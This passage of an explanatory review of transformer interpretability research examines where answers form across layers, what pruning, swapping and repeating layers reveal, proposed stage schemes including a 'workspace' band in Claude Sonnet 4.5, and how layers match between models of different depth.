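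The researchers traced how information moves between tokens by patching vectors from the original story into a version with one changed relation, such as "father" for "brother". In longer stories, restoring the vector at the changed word stopped helping at a lower layer than in shorter ones, so the information had already moved to later tokens by that layer. On average, it also reached the last token at a lower layer, although this did not happen in stories with more varied relations. In the larger models, longer chains thus seem to make tokens start exchanging information at lower layers and the answer appear at higher ones.

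Róbert Csordás and colleagues had earlier found no evidence that models use more depth on questions with more steps. Curth and colleagues point out that this study averaged over all the tokens of each answer, which could hide an effect on the decisive token.

Curth and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories, either with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights (here only in the attention blocks), or by updating every weight in the model. After LoRA, answers became readable at about the same depth as before, regardless of the story's length. After full training, they became readable in much earlier layers, especially in the larger models, and long stories needed more layers than short ones. With both methods, the models exchanged information between tokens over more layers when the chain of family relationships was longer.

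Full training caused the models to lose their general language ability and do worse on stories longer than those in their training data. Even so, the output onset moved while the number of layers stayed the same, which would not happen if the onset always came at a fixed fraction or a fixed count of layers.

### One easy prompt and one hard prompt

The boundary of a stage may therefore depend on the input as well as the model. Suppose that, in a 32-layer model, the answer to the two-hop story about Elizabeth appears at layer 20 and the answer to a ten-hop story appears at layer 28. With equal numbers of each, the average onset is layer 24, or 75% of depth, although neither answer appears there. If nine stories in ten are short, the average drops to about layer 21, or 65%. This shift of about three layers comes entirely from the change in the mix of prompts.

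A second 32-layer model might reach every answer at layer 24. With equal numbers of short and long stories, the two models would have the same average onset, but a monitor reading layer 25 would find every answer in the second model and only the easy ones in the first.

Real text mixes easy and hard tokens within a sentence. In a response from GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, Chen and colleagues found that words such as "and" and "is" often came close to their final probabilities at fairly low layers. Tokens that followed "+" or "=", and the answer, "13", did so at much higher layers. Once the model had written "13", later occurrences of it appeared at lower layers.

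Other evidence suggests a more stable boundary. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) looked for the layer where the average rank of a model's eventual multiple-choice answer improved most. Within each of four models, that layer was the same on three benchmarks. On a fourth benchmark, a set of graduate-level questions, it stayed the same in two models, moved by one layer in Granite-3.3-2B and moved from layer 18 to layer 23 in Llama-3.1-8B. But every question called for a single letter, so the form of the output never varied. They also averaged the ranks before looking for the layer, so their results can't show whether, within a benchmark, it came later for hard questions than for easy ones.

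Models that reason in writing can use extra tokens instead of extra layers on a hard problem. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that probes could read DeepSeek-R1's final answer from about layer 20 upwards. Probes could also read the answer from the same layers on a harder benchmark, but it became readable much more gradually. The study attributes this to real computation during the written reasoning.

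An answer that a probe finds partway through such reasoning may not be the model's final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), probes at layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B identified the next answer the model would mention 91% of the time, but its final answer only 21%.

### Output onset in different models

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, compared where answers first appear in models with 16 to 42 layers, using 2,256 factual questions with recurring answers, such as a person's country of citizenship. For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the vectors of the questions that received that answer, then measured how often a new question's vector was closest to the average for its own answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this share jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15.

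The jump also marked a change in how much the vectors affected the answer. Rana shifted the vectors for wrongly answered questions by the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers. This corrected at most 1% of errors at the depths tested before the jump and 83–97% at 90% of depth, though Rana cautions that such large, late shifts could write the answer in directly.

| Model | Layers | Onset | Relative depth | Layers before the end | Measurement | Source |
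|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 62.5% | 6 | vectors group by answer | Rana |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 71% | 8 | same | Rana |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 47% | 17 | same | Rana |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 62% | 16 | same | Rana |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 18 | 56% | 14 | choice of letter | Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 20 | 62.5% | 12 | same | Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal |
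| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 25 | 69% | 11 | same | Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 40 | 32 | 80% | 8 | same | Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 71 | 89% | 9 | Chinese overtakes English | Wendler and colleagues |

In Rana's four models, relative depth predicts the onset layer better than distance from the end does. Placing every onset at the average relative depth, 61%, gives an average error of 2.1 layers, compared with 4.8 for the average distance from the end. In the multiple-choice results, distance from the end predicts better, with an average error of 1.8 layers compared with 2.7 for relative depth. However, those models have only 32 to 40 layers, and the one with the most layers, Granite, has the fewest parameters, so the effects of depth and size are hard to separate. Rana's models are a better test because their depths vary more, but their onsets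 range from 47% to 71% of depth, which is too wide a spread for a strict fixed fraction.

Results from the three Llama 2 models suggest that different parts of output formation could scale differently with model depth. The probability of the English word rose around the middle of all three models, which fits a stage that starts at a fixed fraction of depth. The final rise of the Chinese word took up the last five layers in each, or 16% of the smallest model and 6% of the largest, so its length fits a fixed number of layers instead. This comparison covers a much wider range of model depths than the other two, but it uses only one model family and relies on the logit lens.

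## What happens when layers are removed, swapped or repeated

Lenses and probes show where information can be read in a model. Removing a layer tests whether the model can work without it, and often it can. In 2024, researchers deleted nearly half the layers of Llama 2 70B, mostly late ones, with little effect on its score on a broad multiple-choice exam. This is surprising if the late layers form the output, and it is unclear what the removed layers were doing.

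### Why a model can survive the loss of a layer

The final vector is the embedding plus everything the layers add, so deleting layer 20 removes one term from the sum. It also changes the later terms, because layer 21 now receives the vector as layer 19 left it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, argue that this does little harm if layer 20 barely changed the vector, since layer 21 still gets nearly the input it was trained on. If each layer replaced the vector instead of adding to it, deleting one would give the next layer an input entirely unlike those it was trained on. By the same argument, early layers should be harder to remove than late ones, because more of the network builds on their output.

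### Scoring layers by how much they change the vector

Two scores based on this idea are common. Let x be the vector that enters a layer or block of layers, and y the vector that leaves it. Both scores start from the cosine of the angle between them, cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. Gromov and colleagues use the angular distance across a whole block, measured at the last token and averaged over many texts:

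angular distance = arccos(cos(x, y)) / π.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score one layer at a time and average over all tokens:

block influence = 1 − average of cos(x, y).

A low score marks a layer or block for removal. Suppose that vectors have only two dimensions, and that an early and a late layer both add (0, 1):

| | Enters | Leaves | Cosine | Angular distance | Block influence |
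|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.707 | 0.250 | 0.293 |
| Late layer | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | 0.995 | 0.032 | 0.005 |

Both layers made the same addition, but the late layer's block influence is about 60 times lower because the vector was already long when it arrived. If the second number decides between "Paris" and "Rome", the late layer determines the answer, yet pruning by block influence would remove it before the early layer. The scores measure how far a layer turns the vector, and later layers may depend heavily on a small turn.

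### The 2024 results

Gromov and colleagues tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. To remove a given number of layers, they deleted the block of that length with the smallest angular distance. They then "healed" the model by training it a little more on ordinary web text.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy stayed almost flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. This happened when 45–55% of layers had been removed in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Depth alone can't predict these differences, since Llama 2 7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2 all have 32 layers but could lose anywhere from about eight to more than 14 before accuracy fell.

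The removed layers had contributed to next-token prediction. After healing, the models' prediction error on web text rose steadily with every layer removed, even where MMLU accuracy was flat. An MMLU answer is correct as long as the model scores the right letter above the three others, so a model can lose a good deal of precision before its accuracy drops.

Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last one. Without healing, accuracy soon collapsed. With healing, this simple method did nearly as well as the one based on angular distance. Healing changes the remaining layers, so a healed model's success shows only that those layers can be adjusted to work without the deleted block. The original model may still have used it.

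Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from four models without further training. In the table, layer 1 is the first layer. In the XSum test, a model summarizes an article in one sentence.

| Model | Layers | Removed | Relative depth | MMLU | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 22–30 | 69–94% | 45.4 → 44.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 27–36 | 68–90% | 55.0 → 54.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
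| Baichuan2-7B | 32 | 23–31 | 72–97% | 53.9 → 45.8 | 20.8 → 0.0 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 40 | 27–36 | 68–90% | 59.5 → 52.1 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

Without nine of its layers, Llama 2 7B kept nearly all its accuracy on the MMLU exam but could no longer write a summary, so MMLU accuracy alone is not enough to show that those layers were redundant.

In all four models the removed block starts at about 70% of depth. This doesn't by itself support the fixed-fraction claim, because Men and colleagues chose in advance to remove about a quarter of each model, and a block of that size that ends just short of the top has to start near 70%.

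The last layer was harder to remove than other late layers. Deleting it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Deleting only the layer's attention block left perplexity at 7.7, while deleting only its MLP raised it to 12.4. Men and colleagues suggest that the last MLP works as part of the unembedding. This is consistent with a short output stage at the very end of the network, but they tested the attention block and MLP separately in only one model.

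### Reasoning, or just longer answers?

Gromov and colleagues offered two explanations for why removing layers harms some abilities more than others. Late layers might matter for reasoning but not for stored knowledge, or they might matter whenever a model has to write many tokens before it answers. To choose between these, they ran three more tests on pruned versions of Llama 2 70B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, accuracy fell as soon as they removed any layers. Accuracy stayed flat at first on MMLU questions that the model answered after writing out its reasoning. They took this as early support for the first explanation, since writing at length did not make MMLU accuracy more sensitive to pruning.

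The MMLU result is weak evidence, however. Written reasoning had lowered the unpruned model's accuracy from about 69% to 43%, so the reasoning can't have been helping much. HellaSwag is also an odd test of reasoning, and a later study got a different result on it. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deleted one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B, and HellaSwag accuracy dropped by up to 30 points for early layers and hardly at all for middle and late ones. A model may tolerate losing any single late layer but not several together.

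Song and colleagues also showed that which layers matter depends on the scoring method. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, only the earliest layers mattered. When the models had to write until they reached an answer, removing middle or late layers also caused large drops in score.

This makes sense if a model chooses the letter fairly early. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal placed that choice at 56–80% of depth in their four models, so removing many of the layers above it could leave the same letter ranked first.

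Mathematics did not depend on layers at a consistent depth either. In Qwen3-8B, GSM8K accuracy depended heavily on the 7th, 24th and 36th layers (19%, 67% and 100% of depth), and fell by more than 50 points in the worst cases. In Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it that DeepSeek trained on outputs from its R1 model, the largest losses came from deleting shallow and middle layers. Retrieving a value from a list of key–value pairs, by contrast, depended almost entirely on the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where deleting one layer could lower the score by up to 80 points.

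Removing layers does even more damage when a model has to write a much longer answer. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, pruned Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two models that write long chains of thought. As they removed layers from Qwen3-8B, its MMLU accuracy declined gradually, but its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, was close to zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. The unpruned models did better when allowed more thinking tokens, up to 8,192. Removing two or three layers eliminated this benefit in Qwen3-8B, and removing one severely weakened it in s1.1-7B.

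The pruned models often got stuck repeating themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared in it at least ten times. When they used block influence to choose the layers, the share of looping answers from Qwen3-8B rose from 10% to 40% after one deletion and 100% after two. Further training on up to 10,000 worked examples almost eliminated these loops, but accuracy stayed well below the original model's. When they deleted layers one at a time, almost every layer mattered for AIME24.

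Removing late layers could harm long answers more than short ones even if those layers don't carry out reasoning, because any kind of damage has more chances to cause an error in a long answer. Suppose deleting a layer gives each token a 0.1% chance of a fatal error. A five-token answer would avoid such an error 99.5% of the time, but a 5,000-token answer would do so less than 1% of the time. Deleting a layer that only sharpened the choice of words could therefore have little effect on short exam answers and still ruin a long proof.

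Repeated attempts help to test this, because a model that makes random errors should sometimes solve the problem anyway. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, gave models up to 2,048 attempts at each mathematics problem. The original Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 29 of the 30 problems in AIME 2026 at least once. With 30% of its layers removed, it solved three, or five when they doubled the length limit. Rare errors can't explain this drop, because a model with even a 1% chance of solving a problem would almost certainly solve it at least once in 2,048 attempts. Frequent errors could explain it, since at an error rate of 0.3% per token, a 5,000-token answer would be error-free only about once in three million attempts.

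Song and Zheng also compared reducing a model's depth with reducing its width. Their main models are mixtures of experts, in which each MLP consists of many smaller networks and each token uses only a few. Removing half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash left the share of problems solved at least once roughly unchanged, averaged over four benchmarks. Removing half the layers reduced that share to 9.4% and 5.4% of its original value, respectively. The comparison favours removing experts, because each token still passes through as many experts as before, whereas removing layers reduces the computation per token.

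Llama 2 70B could also lose roughly half its layers before its MMLU score collapsed. That does not prove that newer models make better use of their depth, because Song and Zheng used harder tests and did no healing.

### Do models use their depth efficiently?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined what the late layers contribute, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the additions made by later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed them a great deal, much more than skipping one in the second half. Yet layers in the second half mattered about as much as early ones for predicting the current token. These later layers seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another.

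Another version of the experiment skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. Later tokens therefore mainly use results from the first half. This is some of the best evidence for a boundary between preparing content and forming the output, because it comes from interventions and because the logit lens began to approach the final prediction at about the same depth.

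The small effect of late layers on later tokens is probably compatible with the collapse of long reasoning in pruned models, because Csordás and colleagues measured that effect with the text held fixed. When a model writes its own text, a late layer can change which token it writes, and every later token then builds on that choice. Written reasoning can therefore need late layers even if they only refine the current prediction.

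Their finding that harder questions do not use more depth, which Curth and colleagues later disputed, came from what they call a depth score:

depth score = Σ ℓ e(ℓ) / Σ e(ℓ),

where e(ℓ) is the effect of skipping layer ℓ on the processing of later tokens. The score is an average layer number, weighted by importance. It stayed about the same for mathematics problems of increasing difficulty and for questions with more steps, with 20 examples at each level. However, small transformers that they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. Using a fixed amount of depth is therefore not a necessary consequence of the transformer design.

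To see what a deeper model does with its extra layers, one study trained linear maps to predict the vectors of Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, from those of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more steps. If the extra layers did something new, no layer of the small model should predict them well. Under the fixed-fraction claim, layer 21 of the small model should correspond to layer 36 of the large one. Under the fixed-count claim, which counts from the end, it should correspond to layer 41. The result favours layer 36, but it comes from only two models in one family. Some of the match is also unavoidable because both models start from the same kind of input and end with the same kind of output.

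### Why agreement on removable layers proves little

Two models can have removable layers at the same depth even if those layers do different things. A layer might duplicate work done elsewhere, make a small improvement that the benchmark doesn't register, or support an ability that the benchmark doesn't test. Of the results so far, the steady rise in prediction error is probably an example of the second case, and the lost ability to write summaries is probably an example of the third.

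There is also some evidence that parts of some layers do almost nothing. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) examines attention heads that direct most of their attention to the marker at the start of the text, which carries little information. These heads were concentrated in deeper layers, and removing them barely changed accuracy.

Men and colleagues showed mathematically that late layers get low block influence scores even when a model's weights are random. Most current designs normalise each block's input, so the residual stream grows while each block's addition stays about the same size and changes the stream proportionally less. Low scores for late layers in two models therefore don't show that the models learned the same stages.

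Which layers are removed also depends on the data. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) used seven search methods to choose seven or nine layers to remove from three models with about 8 billion parameters each. When the aim was to keep perplexity low on web text, the searches mostly chose a continuous run of middle-to-late layers. The chosen layers were more scattered when the aim was to keep the right answers to commonsense questions more likely than the wrong ones.

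The two selections had very different effects on perplexity. Removing the seven layers in the best web-text selection raised average perplexity on three collections of text from 10.3 to 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 15.6 to 22.9 in Qwen3-8B. Removing the seven in the best commonsense selection raised it to 166 and 162. Kim and colleagues used only 64 text samples and one random seed, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise. They conclude that redundancy is not a fixed property of a model.

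Swapping layers gives yet another ranking. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared two tests. One copies a layer's weights over another layer's, so one function runs twice and the other disappears. The other swaps two layers' positions, so both still run but in a different order. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layers that could swap positions did several times less damage than deleting layers that could replace each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests were equally good for choosing which layers to delete. Lad and colleagues also used swaps and deletions, to divide whole networks into stages.

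CKA, which measures how similarly two layers arrange a set of items, was a poorer guide to which layer could be removed from Qwen3-8B. Removing the layer chosen by CKA raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer chosen by swapping layers. Layers that represent texts in much the same way can still do different work, so bright blocks on a CKA map don't show that their layers are interchangeable.

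Garcia's measurements do support one boundary, between the first and second layers. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, copying one layer over its neighbour changed the output little for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs (KL divergence below 0.10), but much more for the first two layers (2.60). This agrees with the view that the first layer belongs with the embedding. Garcia also reports divergences above 2.0 for every pair that includes the last layer. The two results can't both be right, because the last two layers are one of the 22 pairs reported below 0.10.

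### Running layers twice

Repeating a block of layers tests whether the block can use its own output. If the block normally turns a vector h into F(h), repeating it gives F(F(h)), so its first layer receives the output of its last layer. Repetition should fail if each layer uses a different format for its vectors.

David Noel Ng reported in 2026 that repeating seven middle layers of the 80-layer Qwen2-72B, without changing any weights, produced an 87-layer model that scored higher on benchmarks than the original. Later tests on Qwen3.5-27B also found gains from repeating middle layers. This suggests that neighbouring middle layers use a shared format for their inputs and outputs, as one would expect of layers within a single stage.

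But repeating early layers may also help. *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, EMNLP 2025) found that repeating the initial attention layers once or twice often improved performance considerably, with or without further training. This is compatible with Ng's result, because Ng repeated whole layers while Eyal and colleagues repeated only attention. Together, though, the two results make it hard to use repetition to identify a reasoning stage in the middle of the network.

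A gain also doesn't show that the model reasons for longer. Write the block as F(h) = h + g(h), where g(h) is what it adds. Repeating it gives

F(F(h)) = h + g(h) + g(h + g(h)),

which is close to h + 2g(h) if the block's addition barely affects what it adds the second time. In that case the second pass mostly doubles the strength of the first. Running the block once and doubling its addition would separate the two explanations: if that produced the same gain, the extra computation was not the cause.

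## Dividing the whole network into stages and matching layers between models

Some researchers combine lenses, probes and layer removal to divide a whole network into stages. Others look for the layer in one model that most resembles a given layer in another, without defining stages. Both approaches are directly relevant to relative depth, but they don't always place the boundaries at the same points.

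### Four stages in small open models

Lad and colleagues base their proposed four-stage scheme on 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they deleted a layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, making one such change at a time. The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, but the damage was very uneven.

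Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in some models but not in GPT-2. In the layers between, both changes did little damage, and swapping did less than deleting. Lad and colleagues take this to suggest that some neighbouring layers would give much the same result in either order.

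These tests separate the two ends of the network from the middle, but they can't divide the middle into stages, so the scheme relies on other evidence for that.

The first stage, detokenization, joins word fragments and names. Attention in the early layers goes mostly to nearby tokens and gradually becomes less local with depth, so it gives no clear point where the stage ends. To find heads that join fragments, the researchers compared 16-token sequences that ended in a long word split into four tokens, such as "circumnavigate", with sequences that did not. In Pythia-2.8B, one head in layer 2 carried information from the earlier fragments to the last one, which is good evidence that some joining happens early.

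In the second stage, feature engineering, the model computes what words mean in context. Linear probes predicted whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Their accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The entropy of the logit lens predictions stayed high through the early and middle layers, so the probes could decode meaning well before the lens produced a confident prediction.

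The third stage, prediction ensembling, starts at about the midpoint, where that entropy begins to fall. Here the researchers also examined the weights. Each MLP neuron writes in a fixed direction, w_out, and the product

W_U w_out

gives its direct effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. Most neurons affect no token much more than the rest. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers them. In all 16 models, prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint. They were most common at about 85% of depth and became rarer over the last tenth of the network.

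"Ensembling" means that many neurons contribute to one prediction. A test on GPT-2 XL used probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". A probe that read a group of prediction neurons did better than any probe that read a single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction.

In the last stage, residual sharpening, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and the MLPs make larger additions to the residual stream. Lad and colleagues tested this by running each of five consecutive layers twice. The final predictions became more confident when these layers were in the second half of the network. Repeating layers at 80–90% of depth also improved benchmark scores.

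The neuron counts and the logit lens both assume that a direction will reach the output unchanged, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence. If a neuron at 30% of depth promotes "Paris" only after later layers have rotated its output, it would not count as a prediction neuron. The boundary could therefore come earlier than the midpoint, where both methods place it. The layer-skipping experiments by Csordás and colleagues give better support for the midpoint, because processing at later tokens mainly depended on results from the first half of the network.

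Sharpening is also less general than the scheme suggests. On the family stories that Curth and colleagues used, entropy rose again in the last layers of almost every model. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their stages describe averages and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

### The workspace band in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three regions, which Anthropic's researchers call sensory, workspace and motor. In a CKA map of the Jacobian lens directions, these appear as an early block covering about a third of the network, a long middle block and a short late one. The name "workspace" refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared store that many specialised brain processes can read. The study uses the theory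 as a model of function and takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

Four statistics locate the edges of the middle region:

| Statistic | First third | Workspace band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top words include the model's next token | almost never | slowly more often | jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the lens's scores | near zero | high | falls |
| How long the same top word persists across neighbouring tokens | near chance | well above chance | falls towards chance |
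| Share of the residual stream's dimensions that the lens directions cover | small | large | rises again |

Excess kurtosis is high when a few tokens score far above the rest, so a value near zero suggests the readout is mostly noise. Persistence distinguishes a topic, which can last a whole sentence, from a prediction that changes with every token.

By these measures, the workspace runs from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth. Because there are gaps between the 25 sampled layers, it could start anywhere from 33% to 38% and end anywhere from 92% to 96%.

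All four statistics come from the same lens, so they are not independent evidence. If the lens misses early content, as the R-lens results suggest, all four could show an onset that isn't there. The last statistic uses only the lens's own directions, not the model's activations.

Removing the lens's content from the band shows that the model uses it. The researchers deleted the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a range of layers. Even the heaviest deletion barely affected scores on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification or finding answers in a passage. But scores on two-hop questions fell to near zero, and those on translation and summarizing fell well below the level of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. School mathematics scores dropped much less when the model could write out its steps. These results are evidence about what the middle layers hold, but they don't locate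 the edges of the band.

### Ambiguous words

A separate test avoids the lens. In a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers filled the gap with a blend of two country names:

blend = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A,

where e_A and e_B are the embeddings of the two names and α runs from 0 to 1. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the resulting vector h(α) lay along the line from pure B to pure A. Written as a formula, this is

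share = (h(α) − h(0))·(h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖².

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A at every layer. In the early layers it followed the blend, so an input that was 30% France gave a vector roughly 30% of the way towards France. From about 38% of depth onward, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them as the blend crossed some threshold. The switch was about equally sharp in all of these layers.

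Global workspace theory predicts this kind of all-or-none change, which its supporters call ignition. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, reviewed an early draft and wrote that ignition remained to be shown. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they proposed looking for a threshold by presenting stimuli of graded strength. They then noted that the blending test, added after their draft, showed a quick move to one interpretation.

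The test makes it more likely that something changes in Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% of its depth, but what changes is less certain. The model might just finish identifying the word there, which would mark the end of an early stage as much as the start of a workspace. The blended inputs were also artificial, and all were country names. For unblended names, the Jacobian lens showed the country after only a few layers, so the early layers are partly readable even with Anthropic's own method.

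### The band in other models

The 38% and 92% figures describe Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and say that the transitions are more gradual in some models and sometimes contain smaller blocks. They do not know how the workspace changes with model size. They give layer positions only as percentages, so readers cannot test whether the early region has a fixed number of layers.

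In one experiment, researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions from the same range of relative depth, 38% to 54%, in several models while the models described their experiences. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 switched to flatter, more mechanical language. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its descriptions changed in this way. The range evidently works for the three larger models, but the experiment doesn't show that their bands begin at the same relative depth.

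Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated part of the work with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers. Nanda reports in the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues that the CKA map again had blocks, but they were less distinct. He counted four or five bands, two or three of which overlapped to form the workspace.

Anthropic's sampling of layers makes edges look sharper, which may explain part of the difference. Nanda's lens averaged over 25 prompts, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, but this probably matters less, because ten prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other lenses in Anthropic's tests.

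The other replication results were mixed. The lens worked for finding and changing intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and in prompts with typing errors. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda says could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. On two-hop questions, swapping in a new final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. A readable middle region has some support outside Claude, but a division into exactly three regions has much less. The R-lens showed only two or three bands in this same Qwen model, which makes exactly three regions more doubtful.

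### Matching layers by their nearest neighbours

Layers can be matched between models without naming any stages. Wolfram and Schein gave 2,048 web texts to each of 24 models and recorded the vector at the last token after every layer. For each text x and layer f, they found the set N_f(x) of the ten other texts whose vectors pointed in the most similar directions. The agreement between layer f of one model and layer g of another is

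agreement = average over x of |N_f(x) ∩ N_g(x)| / 10.

In the paper's opening example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared 70% of their neighbours, whereas two unrelated layers would share about 0.5% by chance.

Many of the shared neighbours in that example ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Since the vectors come from the last token, similar endings could easily make texts look alike, but they can't be the whole explanation. At layer 30 of the Llama model, the same text had ten completely different neighbours, and six of them were also its neighbours at layer 40 of Gemma. The texts that counted as similar changed between layers in the same order in both models.

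Wolfram and Schein plotted the agreement between every layer of one model and every layer of another. A bright band of high agreement usually ran diagonally from the first layers of both models to the last. Agreement was about as high in the middle as at the ends, even though the transformer design guarantees a resemblance only at the ends.

For every pair of models, agreement was higher near the diagonal than away from it. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so ordinary tests would exaggerate the evidence. The researchers also compared the results with scrambled grids that kept five-by-five blocks intact, and the largest p-value was still below 0.005.

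This is strong evidence for a shared order, but the test can't choose between the fixed-fraction and fixed-count claims. For models with n and m layers, where n is the larger, the diagonal region contains every pair of layers i and j for which

j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m.

Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Mistral-7B has 32. Layer 16 of Mistral would correspond to layer 40 of Llama if we match layers by relative depth, layer 16 if we count from the start, and layer 64 if we count from the end. The region includes Llama's layers 16 to 64, so it allows all three matches. It covers 61% of the grid.

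Wolfram and Schein report that the best-matching layers were never far from proportional depth. Yet they also say that the early layers of Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to few in the smaller. They describe the same near one-to-one match across the first 15 to 20 layers of large and small models generally. Layer 15 is at 19% of depth in the 80-layer model and 47% in the 32-layer one, so this match is hard to call proportional. The late layers were too similar to one another to match precisely. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs a similar amount of processing to read its input, while larger models can do more optional work in their middle layers.

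The match also depends on the text. When one model was given English texts and the other their German translations, the diagonal became faint, and the middle layers matched one another better than they matched early or late layers. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B matched at all depths on web text, but their later layers diverged on prompts that gave instructions.

### A point where the prompt's representation narrows

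Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, looks for a landmark in the way a model represents a whole prompt. At each layer, let H̃ be a table with one row per token, after subtracting the average row, and let D be the width of the vectors. The table

C = H̃H̃ᵀ / D

records how each pair of tokens varies together. If pᵢ is the share of the total variation along C's i-th main direction (its i-th eigenvector), then

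effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares of the variation give an effective rank of 4. If one has 97% of the variation and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Eliasof measured effective rank in 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. In 99.97% of cases, it reached its lowest point, which Eliasof calls a bottleneck, between the first and last layers and then rose again. In training snapshots of Pythia-410M, the curve was nearly flat at first and the dip appeared gradually, so the transformer design alone doesn't produce it.

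In three models measured at every layer, rewording the prompt, reordering the options or replacing one of them never changed which layer was the bottleneck. This stability within each model does not show that the bottleneck falls at the same relative depth in different models. The main comparison sampled only five depths, including the two ends, so it could locate the minimum only roughly. In Qwen2.5-7B, measured more finely, the bottleneck was at the fourth of 28 layers, which is 14% of depth, or about 0.11 on a scale from the first layer to the last. That is well before the "middle" stage of Eliasof's general description.

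It is unclear whether the bottleneck is a stage with its own function. It stayed in almost the same place when the prompt asked the model to inspect the options without choosing one, so it isn't specific to making a choice. Eliasof also removed the weaker directions at different layers and measured how this changed the relationships between the options at the end. The damage was greatest within one layer of the bottleneck in only one of 12 settings, and random noise of the same size did about as much damage. The bottleneck is a useful reference point, but nearby layers seem to matter at least as much.

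### How similarity scores mislead

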